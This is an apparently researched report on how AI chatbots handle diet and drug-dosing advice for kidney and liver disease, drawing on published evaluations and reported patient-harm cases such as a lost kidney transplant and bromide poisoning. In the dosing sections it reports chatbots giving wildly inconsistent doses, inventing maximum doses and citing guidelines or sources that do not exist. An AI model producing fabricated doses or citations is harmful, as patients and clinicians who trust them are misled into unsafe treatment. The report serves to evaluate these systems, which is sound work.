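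A guideline is therefore the better standard for judging advice on protein in cirrhosis, even though the evidence behind parts of it is thin. Doctors' usual advice is still worth measuring because it shows what patients would otherwise have heard. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek compare well with that advice, since only two of their 36 answers for patients recovering from encephalopathy restricted protein. They may also have been firmer than many doctors about alcohol. All 48 chatbot answers for compensated cirrhosis advised avoiding it, while 73% of the Egyptian doctors recommended complete restriction in chronic liver disease.

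None of this makes Qwen's advice safe. It could undo good care for a patient whose dietitian has just explained the higher protein target. If a patient's doctor would have restricted protein anyway, the chatbot's advice changes little, except that the mistake is harder to correct because it now comes from two sources.

Chatbots often tell users to check with a doctor, and researchers usually count this safeguard in the chatbots' favour. But a patient who gets the right protein target from ChatGPT and then checks with a doctor could be told to eat less protein. For this question, referring patients to a dietitian who follows current liver guidelines would be more useful than just telling them to see a doctor.

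### Fatty liver disease and liver cancer

When researchers added up the food in chatbot menus for liver patients, the totals were far from the targets. HCPLive's *ChatGPT Shows Promise for Guiding Dietary Management of MASLD* (2025) describes how Ozlu Karahan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a one-day menu for each of 48 simulated patients with fatty liver disease. The patients were all 50 years old and inactive, and they ranged from underweight to obese. Their liver stiffness, a measure of scarring, ranged from normal to values typical of cirrhosis. The researchers told ChatGPT which disease the patient had but set no weight-loss goal.

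The menus came close to the dietitians' targets for energy (91% on average) and fibre (88%), but they contained 136% of the target for protein, 133% for fat and only 51% for carbohydrate. Saturated fat, as a share of energy, was 137% of the target, even though ChatGPT's written advice was to eat less of it.

The extra protein would be harmless for many of these patients, and some with cirrhosis might benefit from it, but it would be a poor choice for anyone whose kidneys are also failing. The shortage of carbohydrate is more worrying for the patients with the stiffest livers, because a scarred liver already runs out of stored carbohydrate overnight. ChatGPT also failed to recommend a Mediterranean diet or exercise, both standard advice for fatty liver disease, whereas 65% of the Egyptian doctors recommended the diet.

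Chatbots' answers to questions about liver cancer raised more safety concerns than their answers to Liu's cases, probably because the questions were closer to what the public asks. Much of the dietary advice for cirrhosis also applies to liver cancer, because many people with liver cancer have both conditions. Qian (2026), in *Safety, Accuracy, Empathy, Reliability, and Readability of Responses From Large Language Models*, put 62 questions on nutrition in liver cancer to five chatbots between 2 and 6 June 2026. Five evaluators classed 47 of the 310 answers (15%) as potentially unsafe.

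| Chatbot | Answers rated safe | Potentially unsafe answers (out of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.9% | 5 |
| Gemini | 85.5% | 9 |
| Copilot | 83.9% | 10 |
| Doubao | 83.9% | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 79.0% | 13 |

The differences between the chatbots were not statistically significant. A month earlier, Liu's reviewers had flagged none of ChatGPT's 36 answers for harm, but Qian's evaluators found five of 62 potentially unsafe. DeepSeek's rate was 6% in Liu's results and 21% in Qian's. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a few weeks. The two studies used different questions and different definitions of a dangerous answer. Liu's reviewers could flag only explicit recommendations, whereas Qian's evaluators also counted omissions.

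Many of the errors were omissions. The most common faults included incomplete advice on when to get medical help, general advice without needed qualifications, and too little attention to food safety or to foods that interact with medicines. Some answers also recommended diets or supplements too broadly. An answer with the right protein target can still have any of these faults, such as failing to tell a patient with cirrhosis that new confusion needs urgent care.

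## How reliable are chatbots on drug doses when the kidneys or liver are failing?

Chatbots are not reliable enough to set a drug dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and researchers have hardly tested them on doses for patients with liver disease. In the most detailed kidney test, a chatbot asked the same question three times could give daily doses that differed by a factor of eleven. Doctors make many mistakes with these doses too, mostly by not adjusting the usual dose.

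### Why an ordinary dose becomes too large

A drug taken regularly builds up in the blood until the body removes it as fast as it arrives. The amount removed per hour equals the clearance times the concentration, so once the level settles:

average concentration = dose rate ÷ clearance

Suppose a patient takes 1,200 mg a day of a drug that only the kidneys remove. That is an average of 50 mg an hour, if the body absorbs all of it. With a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the average concentration is 10 mg per litre. If kidney disease cuts the clearance to a quarter, 1.25 litres an hour, the same dose gives 40 mg per litre. A dose of 300 mg a day would bring the average back to 10 mg per litre.

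Few drugs depend on the kidneys alone for removal from the body. If the liver removes half of a drug and the kidneys remove the rest, a patient with a quarter of normal kidney function still has 62.5% of normal total clearance, and the drug's concentration rises to only 1.6 times the usual level. A rule such as "halve the dose in stage 4" would therefore cut the dose too much for this drug and far too little for one that only the kidneys remove.

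The drug also lasts longer in the body. Its half-life, the time the concentration takes to fall by half, is:

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution ÷ clearance

The volume of distribution is the volume of fluid the drug appears to spread through. If it is 20 litres, the half-life in the example rises from 2.8 hours to 11 hours. A drug takes about four half-lives to come close to its final level, which in this patient means about 44 hours instead of 11. An excessive dose can therefore look harmless on the first day. Digoxin, a heart drug, has a half-life of several days in kidney failure, and its level can keep rising for two weeks or more.

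Unlike later doses, the first dose depends on the drug's volume of distribution rather than its clearance. Reaching 10 mg per litre immediately in a volume of 20 litres takes 200 mg, however well the kidneys work. A patient with a severe infection and failing kidneys therefore usually needs a full first dose of an antibiotic, followed by smaller or less frequent doses. A chatbot that cuts every dose in proportion to kidney function would undertreat the infection on the first day, when it is most dangerous.

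### Estimating how much kidney function is left

Drug companies have mostly used the Cockcroft-Gault formula to work out doses for weak kidneys. It estimates creatinine clearance, which stands in for GFR. Getachew, Tadesse and Shibeshi (2015), in *Drug dosage adjustment in hospitalized patients with renal impairment*, give it for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

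For a woman of 80 who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a creatinine clearance of 28 mL/min ((140 − 80) × 55 ÷ (72 × 1.4) × 0.85). CKD-EPI, an equation that many laboratories use to report GFR, gives about 38 for the same woman. Many drug labels change the dose at 30, so she would get the reduced dose under Cockcroft-Gault but not under CKD-EPI.

Such conflicts are common. *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* (Thomas, Glidewell and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that prescribing decisions for 22% of older people would depend on which equation was used and whether the patient's weight was left out or guessed. It also reports that laboratory equations may overestimate kidney function in older people by 29% to 69%, while Cockcroft-Gault may underestimate it by 10%. The British National Formulary,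 the standard British drug reference, recommends Cockcroft-Gault for older patients and for toxic drugs, but most general practices in England receive only the laboratory's figure. A doctor who copies that figure into a chatbot is using the less cautious estimate, probably without meaning to.

Both equations assume that creatinine is steady. In acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function over hours or days, creatinine takes time to rise. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case of a 25-year-old, 60 kg woman whose creatinine has doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 in a day and who has passed no urine for 24 hours. Cockcroft-Gault gives her a clearance of 27 mL/min. Kidneys that make no urine filter almost nothing, so a chatbot could calculate her clearance correctly and still recommend an overdose.

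A chatbot can also put the wrong number into the right formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a medical calculation test, describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 at a clinic visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The model GLM-4.7 used the clinic value. Because the formula divides by creatinine, the estimated clearance was twice as high as it should have been. Even the test's official answer would be a poor guide to dosing this man, since a creatinine that doubles in six days suggests acute kidney injury.

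### Six chatbots on antibiotic doses

Hambrick's team of kidney, intensive care and drug specialists wrote three difficult cases. The first patient was a woman with acute kidney injury who needed the antibiotic cefepime. The second was an 11-year-old boy who also needed cefepime. He was on continuous dialysis after complications of a bone marrow transplant. This slow form of dialysis runs around the clock in intensive care. The third was a 2-year-old girl with acute kidney and liver failure who needed the antibiotic meropenem. She was on continuous dialysis at a very high flow rate to remove ammonia, and was still passing urine.

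Between 22 July and 30 September 2025, six investigators each put all three cases to ChatGPT (GPT-5), Claude (a Sonnet model), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Copilot and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on the medical literature. They used the free versions, except for two investigators who had Copilot through their institutions. Before the test, they had read the research on each case and agreed on an answer. They counted a chatbot's answer as fully agreeing with theirs if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and as partly agreeing if only the total daily dose did. They also compared the chatbots' answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

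Each investigator then gave every case to one chatbot three times, in a new browser session each time, to see whether its answers changed. The last column of the table shows how far the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest, on average.

| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Variation in daily dose on repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
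| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

Average agreement with the literature was 63%. That figure depends heavily on the investigators' view of the right answer. Claude's score fell from 69% to 28% when its answers were compared with Lexicomp instead. Experts often accept a range of doses for patients with kidney or liver failure. The scoring was also strict, because a daily dose slightly off the agreed one counted the same as a tenfold error.

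The variation between answers is harder to dismiss, because measuring it doesn't require a reference answer. For the same patient, ChatGPT's highest daily dose was on average almost six times its lowest. Across all the chatbots, the variation ranged from zero to 1,000%, which means one dose was eleven times another. At least one of those two doses was badly wrong, whatever the right dose was. Claude's figure of 108% excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose.

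Too little antibiotic lets an infection spread, but too much of the antibiotic cefepime can poison the brain. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, a dose that Hambrick and colleagues single out as potentially toxic.

No visible feature of an answer reliably showed whether the dose was right. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles drugs in 15 of its 18 answers, and the investigators judged them appropriate every time, yet its doses varied the most. OpenEvidence, the most accurate chatbot, never used such equations. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 answers, Copilot in one and ChatGPT in none, but Claude agreed with the literature no more often than Copilot did. Real sources were a somewhat better sign. OpenEvidence cited them in every answer, while one of the three Gemini answers whose sources the investigators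 could check cited sources that did not exist. But Perplexity's sources were also all real, and its doses varied widely.

Nearly all the answers (98%) recommended measuring the level of cefepime in the patient's blood. That is good advice, though many hospitals can't measure it quickly enough to help.

The study by Hambrick and colleagues covers only three cases, and two were children on continuous dialysis, whose doses are among the hardest to get right. The questions were also unusually detailed, giving the dialysis machine, filter, flow rate and target concentration, which a tired junior doctor might well leave out. The researchers call their study a descriptive case series, and it can't support a ranking of the chatbots. It does show that a single answer from most of them was not safe to act on.

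### A meropenem answer with two wrong doses

In one of its answers about the 2-year-old girl, Claude calculated well but arrived at a bad dose. The question gave the dialysis flow as 8,000 mL an hour for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. The girl weighed 10 kg and had a surface area of 0.3 square metres. Claude correctly scaled the flow down to about 1,390 mL an hour (8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73). It then took figures from a published model of meropenem and used standard equations to work out the expected clearance, volume of distribution and half-life.

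Claude's answer had few problems up to this point. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion, without showing exactly how it calculated the dose. For a 10 kg child, that is 32 to 40 mg/kg a day. The investigators interpreted the literature as supporting 80 to 120 mg/kg a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg, so Claude's dose was well under half of what she probably needed.

Claude's dose looks high enough if the steady-state formula counts only the drug removed by dialysis. The stricter target in the question was four times the concentration that stops the bacteria, or 8 mg per litre. Dividing Claude's dose of 13 to 17 mg an hour by 1.39 litres an hour, the most the dialysis machine could clear, gives 10 to 12 mg per litre, which is above the target. But the girl was still passing urine, so her kidneys were probably removing some of the drug as well, and the true level would have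 been lower. Claude may have overlooked this, but that is a guess because the answer doesn't include the calculation.

The second error was in the units. Claude converted its dose to 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. If a nurse had set the pump by the hourly figure, the girl would have received 3,100 to 4,100 mg a day, about three or four times the recommended amount. The answer therefore contained both an underdose and an overdose, and her treatment would have depended on which figure the nurse used.

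A doctor could catch the second error in seconds by multiplying the hourly dose by 24 and by the girl's weight, but catching the first requires knowing roughly how much meropenem a child on dialysis should get. Hambrick and colleagues argue that an answer that looks rigorous may be more dangerous than no answer, which seems right for a doctor who has no one with that knowledge to ask.

### 1,600 answers about older patients

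Most dosing questions are more ordinary than these. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) used the real medication lists of 100 older patients who had left a German rehabilitation ward in 2023 and took an average of 11.4 drugs each. The researchers gave each patient's GFR, drugs and doses to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the research tool Scite, and asked whether anything needed adjusting. They asked in German and English and repeated every question eight days later, collecting 1,600 answers between 18 and 30 October 2024. The paper lists ChatGPT's model as a GPT-4o version dated 20 November, after the last question, so the exact version is uncertain.

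A pharmacist scored each answer on a new scale with a maximum of 21 points, and the scores were converted to percentages. An answer could earn up to eight points for correct and accurate doses and up to eight for suitable references, so one with perfect doses but no sources could lose more than a third of the marks. Answers lost points for irrelevant additions and misused terms, and one Gemini answer scored −19%. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76.2% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 42.9% in German.

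Scores tended to fall as kidney function declined, but the correlations were weak, between −0.22 and −0.36 for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite. In English, Copilot and Gemini scored slightly higher on average for patients with severely reduced function than for those with moderately reduced function. The pharmacist also rated potential harm on a World Health Organization scale from none to death. Potential harm rose more clearly as kidney function declined, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 for the same three chatbots. For patients with severely reduced function, the average rating was mild harm with every chatbot.

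Some of that rise would have happened even if the chatbots had been equally careless with every patient. A chatbot that always replied "no change needed" would usually be right at a GFR of 80, where most drugs need no adjustment, but at a GFR of 20 the same reply could leave several drugs at toxic doses. The weaker fall in the quality scores may be a better guide to how much worse the answers themselves became.

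Only eight of the patients had severely reduced kidney function, and none was in the kidney failure category. Another 25 had moderately reduced function, and 67 had normal or slightly reduced function. The chatbots probably wouldn't have done better on patients with kidney failure, but the study can't show how much worse they might have done. The question also left out body weight, the reason for each drug and whether the patient was on dialysis, all of which can change a dose. The pharmacist who scored the answers knew which chatbot had written each one.

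### Why one study found unstable doses and the other stable scores

Hambrick's team found elevenfold differences, while Barbonus and colleagues call the answers "highly reproducible", but the two teams measured different things. Hambrick's team compared doses in milligrams for one patient at a time. Barbonus's team compared average quality scores for groups of 21 to 46 patients, and those scores changed by only 1% to 6% over eight days.

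An average score can stay the same while the doses change. If the right dose is 100 mg and a chatbot recommends 300 mg one week and 600 mg the next, both answers may earn the same low marks. A chatbot can also do better on one patient and worse on another, so the changes cancel out. Barbonus's own data show signs of instability. For patients on 10 to 14 drugs, Gemini's marks for correct doses in English shifted by 16.9% between the two dates and its potential harm by 12.5%, and neither shift is likely to be due to chance.

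The tasks also differed. Barbonus's chatbots checked existing prescriptions, and for most common drugs the product information gives the answer. Hambrick's chatbots had to devise a regimen for patients whom few studies cover. A model that picks its words by probability has one obvious answer to repeat when it checks a common prescription, but several plausible ones when it devises a regimen for these patients.

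A more recent test, of drug choice rather than doses, fits this explanation. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) queried four models on 3 May 2026 about which kidney-protecting drugs were missing for 100 invented patients with CKD, 20 of them on dialysis. They ran each case three times, with randomness set to its minimum. Grok 4.1 Fast listed the same drug classes all three times in 89% of cases, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in just over 80%, and DeepSeek R1 in 60%.

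The question gave the eligibility rules for two of the three drug classes, and the models found 97% to 100% of the omissions in those classes. They differed on whether to start the third class, blood pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys, in patients with a GFR below 15. KDIGO makes no recommendation to start them in these patients. GPT-5.4 suggested the drugs for all 11 such patients who were not on dialysis and for none of the nine who were. Gemini suggested them for only one patient in each group. Both policies are defensible, but a doctor who consulted only one model would not learn that the other policy was an option.

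### Missed interactions and invented dose limits

Patients with kidney failure often take ten or more drugs, and the combination can be dangerous even when each dose is correct. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients*, a preprint, tested how well five models reviewed the drug lists of 50 invented patients, 15 of whom had stage 5 disease, were on dialysis or had a transplant. Each patient took 8 to 12 drugs, and each list contained at least two planted problems. In April and May 2026, each model reviewed every list three times, without multiple-choice options. Four were the models that Yeh and colleagues tested, and the fifth was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

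The reviews left out 22% to 48% of the points the researchers considered critical to safety, depending on the model. The models caught only 33% of the drug combinations that can raise potassium dangerously and 11% of problems with phosphate binder timing.

The rate of invented facts was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for DeepSeek R1. These included maximum doses and citations of guidelines that do not exist. An invented maximum dose looks like a safety precaution, so a doctor who follows it may undertreat the patient and not suspect the chatbot when the drug fails to work.

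### How often doctors miss the adjustment

Doctors often fail to adjust doses for weak kidneys. The largest hospital study here, *Adherence with Dosing Guideline in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* (Drenth-van Maanen, van Marum and colleagues, 2015), examined 1,327 patients who left a Dutch teaching hospital between 2007 and 2011 with a GFR of 10 to 50. All of them took at least one drug that needed a dose limit, and none was on dialysis. Only 53.9% had every dose within the national guideline. Wrong doses averaged twice the recommended maximum, and the worst was eight times the maximum. Two specialists judged that 71.4% of the errors could cause moderate to severe harm.

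The doctors, like the chatbots, did worst with patients who had the poorest kidney function. Of the patients with a GFR below 30, 46.0% had all their doses right, compared with 58.1% of those between 30 and 50. The drop was larger in the Ethiopian hospital that Getachew and colleagues studied in 2013. Doctors there adjusted 51 of 83 prescriptions correctly in stage 3 kidney disease, but only four of 22 in stage 4 and two of 10 in stage 5.

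Error rates elsewhere vary, partly because researchers count errors differently. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of older patients in primary care. In the typical study, 24.9% of patients had at least one drug or dose that was wrong for their kidneys, with a range of 0.6% to 49.1% across studies. In *The Rate of Antibiotic Dosage Adjustment in Renal Dysfunction*, Fahimi, Emami and Rashid Farokhi (2012) found that doctors at an Iranian hospital had adjusted 43.7% of antibiotic prescriptions correctly by one guideline and 61.4% by another. *Assessment of Drug Dosing Appropriateness in Hospitalized Chronic Kidney Disease Patients* covers 440 patients in Saudi Arabia between 2023 and 2025. Of these patients, 30% had at least one drug that doctors should have adjusted but hadn't, and 17% were on a drug they should not have been taking.

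The Dutch doctors' 53.9% and the chatbots' 63% in Hambrick's study measure different tasks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the chatbots did better. The chatbots got a direct question about one drug, while the doctors were discharging patients with many other things to think about, and nobody had asked them to check the kidney doses. Many of the doctors' errors were probably lapses of attention. Printing the GFR on laboratory reports was associated with a rise in fully correct prescribing from 50.7% to 57.0%, and on the hospital's kidney ward 74% of patients left without a dosing error.

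A fairer comparison would give doctors and chatbots the same questions and let both look things up. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* comes close, though its questions cover medicines in general. On the easier questions, primary care doctors who had the relevant drug labels got 67.4% right. AMIE, a research system from Google that could search two drug references, got 73.8%. Doctors evidently make mistakes even with the label open. A chatbot could well help by reminding a busy doctor that a dose needs checking, which is much easier than choosing the new dose.

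### Drug doses in liver disease

The kidneys remove many drugs by filtration, so GFR is a useful guide for all of them. No single measure does the same for the liver, because it breaks drugs down with many enzymes, and disease damages some more than others. How fast the liver breaks down a drug also depends on how much blood reaches the liver cells and how tightly the drug binds to blood proteins, which a scarred liver makes less of.

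Blood that bypasses the liver can matter even more for drugs taken by mouth. Suppose a healthy liver destroys 90% of a drug arriving from the gut, so 10% reaches the rest of the body. If half the blood from the gut bypasses the liver, all of the drug in that half reaches the rest of the body, along with 10% of the drug in the other half. The total is 55% of the drug, more than five times the usual amount.

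Drug labels often use the Child-Pugh score in place of a measurement of liver function. A doctor gives one to three points each for bilirubin, albumin, blood clotting, ascites and encephalopathy. The usual classes are A for 5 or 6 points, B for 7 to 9, and C for 10 to 15 (Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*). A label may then advise halving the dose in class B and not using the drug in class C.

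The Child-Pugh score was developed to predict how patients would fare after surgery, and it tracks drug clearance only loosely. A patient with severe ascites and four normal results has 7 points, as does a patient with no ascites, a moderately raised bilirubin and a moderately low albumin. The drug label gives the same dose for both, though their livers may handle the drug quite differently. This makes a chatbot's dose for a patient with cirrhosis harder to mark right or wrong than a dose for a patient with a known GFR.

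Newer models can usually work out the Child-Pugh score. In April 2026, Masthoff and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the hospital reports of 106 patients with liver cancer, and it got the score wrong for five of them (4.7%). GPT-4 had got 13.2% wrong with the same short question in December 2024. Neither model was asked to choose a dose. GPT-5.4's remaining mistakes were mostly in reading the reports rather than in applying the scoring rules.

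Patients with cirrhosis are perhaps most likely to ask about the dose of paracetamol, known as acetaminophen in the United States. The liver turns most of each dose into harmless products and a small part into a poison, which it neutralises with a substance called glutathione. In cirrhosis the drug stays in the blood longer, and patients who eat badly or drink heavily may be short of glutathione. The usual maximum for healthy adults is 4 grams a day, but liver specialists commonly advise patients with cirrhosis to take no more than 2 grams, which is four 500 mg tablets.

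Within that limit, paracetamol is generally the safest ordinary painkiller for these patients. A chatbot can therefore be wrong either by quoting the 4-gram limit or by advising against paracetamol altogether, which may lead the patient to take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen reduces blood flow to the kidneys and makes bleeding more likely, and in a patient with ascites it can cause kidney failure.

Models often misjudge paracetamol doses even for healthy adults. Kousar, Han and colleagues (*Can I Take Another Dose?*, 2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and graded the answers against American label rules. Eight models answered each question five times. Their accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules forbid. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved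 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but not the limit of 1,000 mg per dose.

Repeating the question did little to catch wrong answers. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time but was right on only 54.8% of the questions. It was cautious, and many of its errors were requests for more information when the question already contained enough. For a patient with cirrhosis, such errors are much better than GPT-4o-mini's.

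There is very little evidence beyond this. The 2-year-old in Hambrick's paper had liver failure, but the kidneys remove most meropenem, so her case tested kidney dosing. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) built a tool that answers from 1,343 entries in a government database of drugs that can injure the liver. The tool addresses whether a drug can harm a healthy liver, which is a separate question from how much of it a damaged liver can handle.

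Researchers could build a first test of doses in cirrhosis without much difficulty by adding "I have cirrhosis" to the questions that Kousar and colleagues collected. The label rules allow a person taking 500 mg tablets up to 3,000 mg of paracetamol a day, and they allow up to 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day. A model that still approved either amount for a person with cirrhosis would be giving dangerous advice.

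## What harm to patients has been documented?

Few people are known to have been harmed after following a chatbot's advice. Only one of the widely reported cases involves kidney failure, that of a transplant recipient in Hyderabad, India, who stopped her medicines and lost her new kidney. None involves cirrhosis. Most of the injuries are beyond doubt, but it is much less certain what the chatbots wrote and whether the patients would have acted differently without them.

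### A lost transplant in Hyderabad

The Times of India's *Doctors warn against relying on AI tools for medical advice* (2025) made the Hyderabad case public in November 2025. The woman, 30, had spent seven years on dialysis before she received a kidney at the Nizam's Institute of Medical Sciences. According to Sree Bhushan Raju, a senior nephrologist there, ChatGPT told her she no longer needed her drugs because her creatinine was normal. She stopped taking them. Within weeks her creatinine rose again, and she needed surgery and went back on dialysis.

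If ChatGPT told her that, its reasoning was backwards. The immune system attacks a donated kidney as foreign tissue, so recipients take immunosuppressive drugs for as long as the kidney lasts. A normal creatinine level is a sign that the drugs are working. Without them, rejection can destroy a healthy transplant within weeks.

The newspaper's reporter writes that she stopped taking antibiotics, while Raju speaks of "all her medication". Raju's version fits the outcome better. Many transplant recipients take an antibiotic for some months to prevent infection, and stopping only that would not usually make a patient lose the kidney so quickly. The difference also affects how bad the advice was. Doctors eventually stop the preventive antibiotic in many patients, so advice to stop it might only have been premature, but no transplant doctor would stop the anti-rejection drugs because of a good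 creatinine result.

There is little reason to doubt that she lost the kidney, since a senior doctor at the transplant hospital described it. The evidence about ChatGPT's role is much weaker, because the newspaper prints none of the conversation and doesn't give its date or the version of ChatGPT. She may have asked whether she could stop her tablets, or just what a normal creatinine means and drawn her own conclusion. She could easily have told her doctors the same story in either case.

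Transplant recipients were also stopping their drugs long before chatbots existed. In a 2004 review by Butler and colleagues, about 36% of kidney transplant losses in the typical study came after the patient had not taken the drugs as prescribed. Some patients stop because they feel well and are tired of the side effects, and others because they run out of money. ChatGPT may have given this woman the idea or confirmed one she already had.

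AI Incident Database's *Incident 1281*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two reports of the case, but the second, from an AI training website, appears to be a rewrite of the newspaper article. Its copy in the database repeats the reporter's version about antibiotics and adds no new witness. The database lists the harms as "alleged", which is a fair description.

### A zero-salt diet and low sodium

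The same newspaper article describes a 62-year-old man with diabetes who followed a diet plan from ChatGPT. The plan reportedly cut out all salt. He lost weight suddenly, and his blood sodium fell to a dangerous level. Low sodium makes water move into cells, including brain cells, and in severe cases it causes confusion, seizures and coma.

The advice resembles an exaggerated version of the usual limit of 2 grams of sodium a day. If a chatbot turned that limit into a ban, the mistake would be easy to overlook because "less salt" is such familiar advice.

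A salt-free diet alone rarely causes dangerously low sodium, because healthy kidneys can retain almost all the sodium they filter. A severe fall usually needs another cause, such as a diuretic, drinking a great deal of water, or kidneys that waste sodium. High blood sugar also lowers the sodium reading, because it draws water out of cells and dilutes the blood. Badly controlled diabetes can cause sudden weight loss too. The article gives no blood results and doesn't list his medicines, so it's unclear how much the diet contributed. The diet may well have endangered an already vulnerable man, but this case is weaker evidence of harm than the other one from Hyderabad.

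### Bromide instead of table salt

The best medical evidence is a case report about a man with normal kidneys. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes how he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Sodium bromide looks and dissolves much like salt, but bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the brain. Doctors used bromide as a sedative a century ago, when it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions.

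The man was 60 and had no psychiatric history when he came to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. A routine blood test showed an anion gap (sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate) of 141 − (126 + 36), or −21. The gap is normally positive.

The laboratory's chloride test also responds to bromide, so his chloride reading of 126 was false. A dedicated test later found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. By then he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital was holding him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug.

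The patient explained what he had done only as he improved. He had read about the harms of table salt and noticed that all the advice was about sodium, not chloride. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months.

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw that conversation, and they write that nobody will know exactly what ChatGPT told him. Based on the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

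That test makes the man's account believable but doesn't prove it. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and according to the case report, what he read was probably about another purpose, such as cleaning. The answer may therefore have been chemically correct but dangerous as dietary advice. A doctor would almost certainly have asked why he wanted to know.

Retellings were less careful. The Jerusalem Post quoted the researchers' statement that they could not know what ChatGPT had written, but also reported as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap without specific health warnings. The Times of India described the conversation as a diet plan that told the patient to replace all his table salt, and placed him in New York. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) places the hospital in Seattle. The wrong city is trivial in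 itself, but it is a reason for caution about both Hyderabad cases, for which The Times of India is the only original source.

Current chatbots seem less likely to make this mistake. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, asked four chatbots the question in October 2026, and none suggested bromide. He found that the remaining problem was what the answers left out. Nobody has the man's original wording, so any retest relies on a guess at it, and a different wording could produce a different answer.

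A patient with kidney failure would do much worse on the same diet. Working kidneys clear half the bromide in the body in about 12 days, and intravenous saline speeds this up by increasing urine output. A patient who passes little or no urine would accumulate bromide faster and would probably need dialysis to remove it. Doctors might also not think of bromide, because confusion in such a patient would have several more obvious explanations.

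### Google's summaries of liver tests

People can get AI health advice without opening a chatbot, because Google often places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave misleading health information, including about liver blood tests.

When people searched for the normal range for liver tests, Google gave numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports the concern that people could wrongly conclude their results were healthy. For example, one of the usual tests measures ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells. Many laboratories treat anything up to about 40 units per litre as normal, but the American College of Gastroenterology has put the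 upper limit for healthy people at 25 for women and 33 for men. A woman with a result of 38 could find it inside a published range and not go back to her doctor.

In advanced cirrhosis, so few working liver cells may remain that little ALT leaks out, and the result can look normal. A patient who compares it with an accurate range, even one adjusted for sex, can therefore be falsely reassured. Doctors read ALT together with other blood tests, scans and the patient's history for this reason.

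The Guardian also found a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK, a charity, said this was wrong and could leave patients too weak for treatment. The pancreas makes the enzymes that digest fat, so many of these patients digest it badly. The usual remedy is to take replacement enzymes with meals so that they can keep eating energy-rich food. Avoiding fat may sound sensible, but patients who do so struggle more to keep up the weight they may need to withstand surgery or chemotherapy. The old protein restriction in cirrhosis also sounded sensible but could leave patients undernourished.

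Google removed its AI summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google acted on specific phrases, not on health searches in general. Slightly reworded versions of the liver questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

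Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and tries to make broad improvements. It also said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information was often not inaccurate. The liver ranges may have been accurate, but the objection was that they lacked context.

The Guardian's investigation found errors that experts considered dangerous, but it did not identify a patient who had skipped a liver appointment or stopped eating fat because of a summary. Like the studies in which specialists grade chatbot answers, it is evidence of potential harm, although the newspaper found its examples in a product that a huge number of people already use.

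### A Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI

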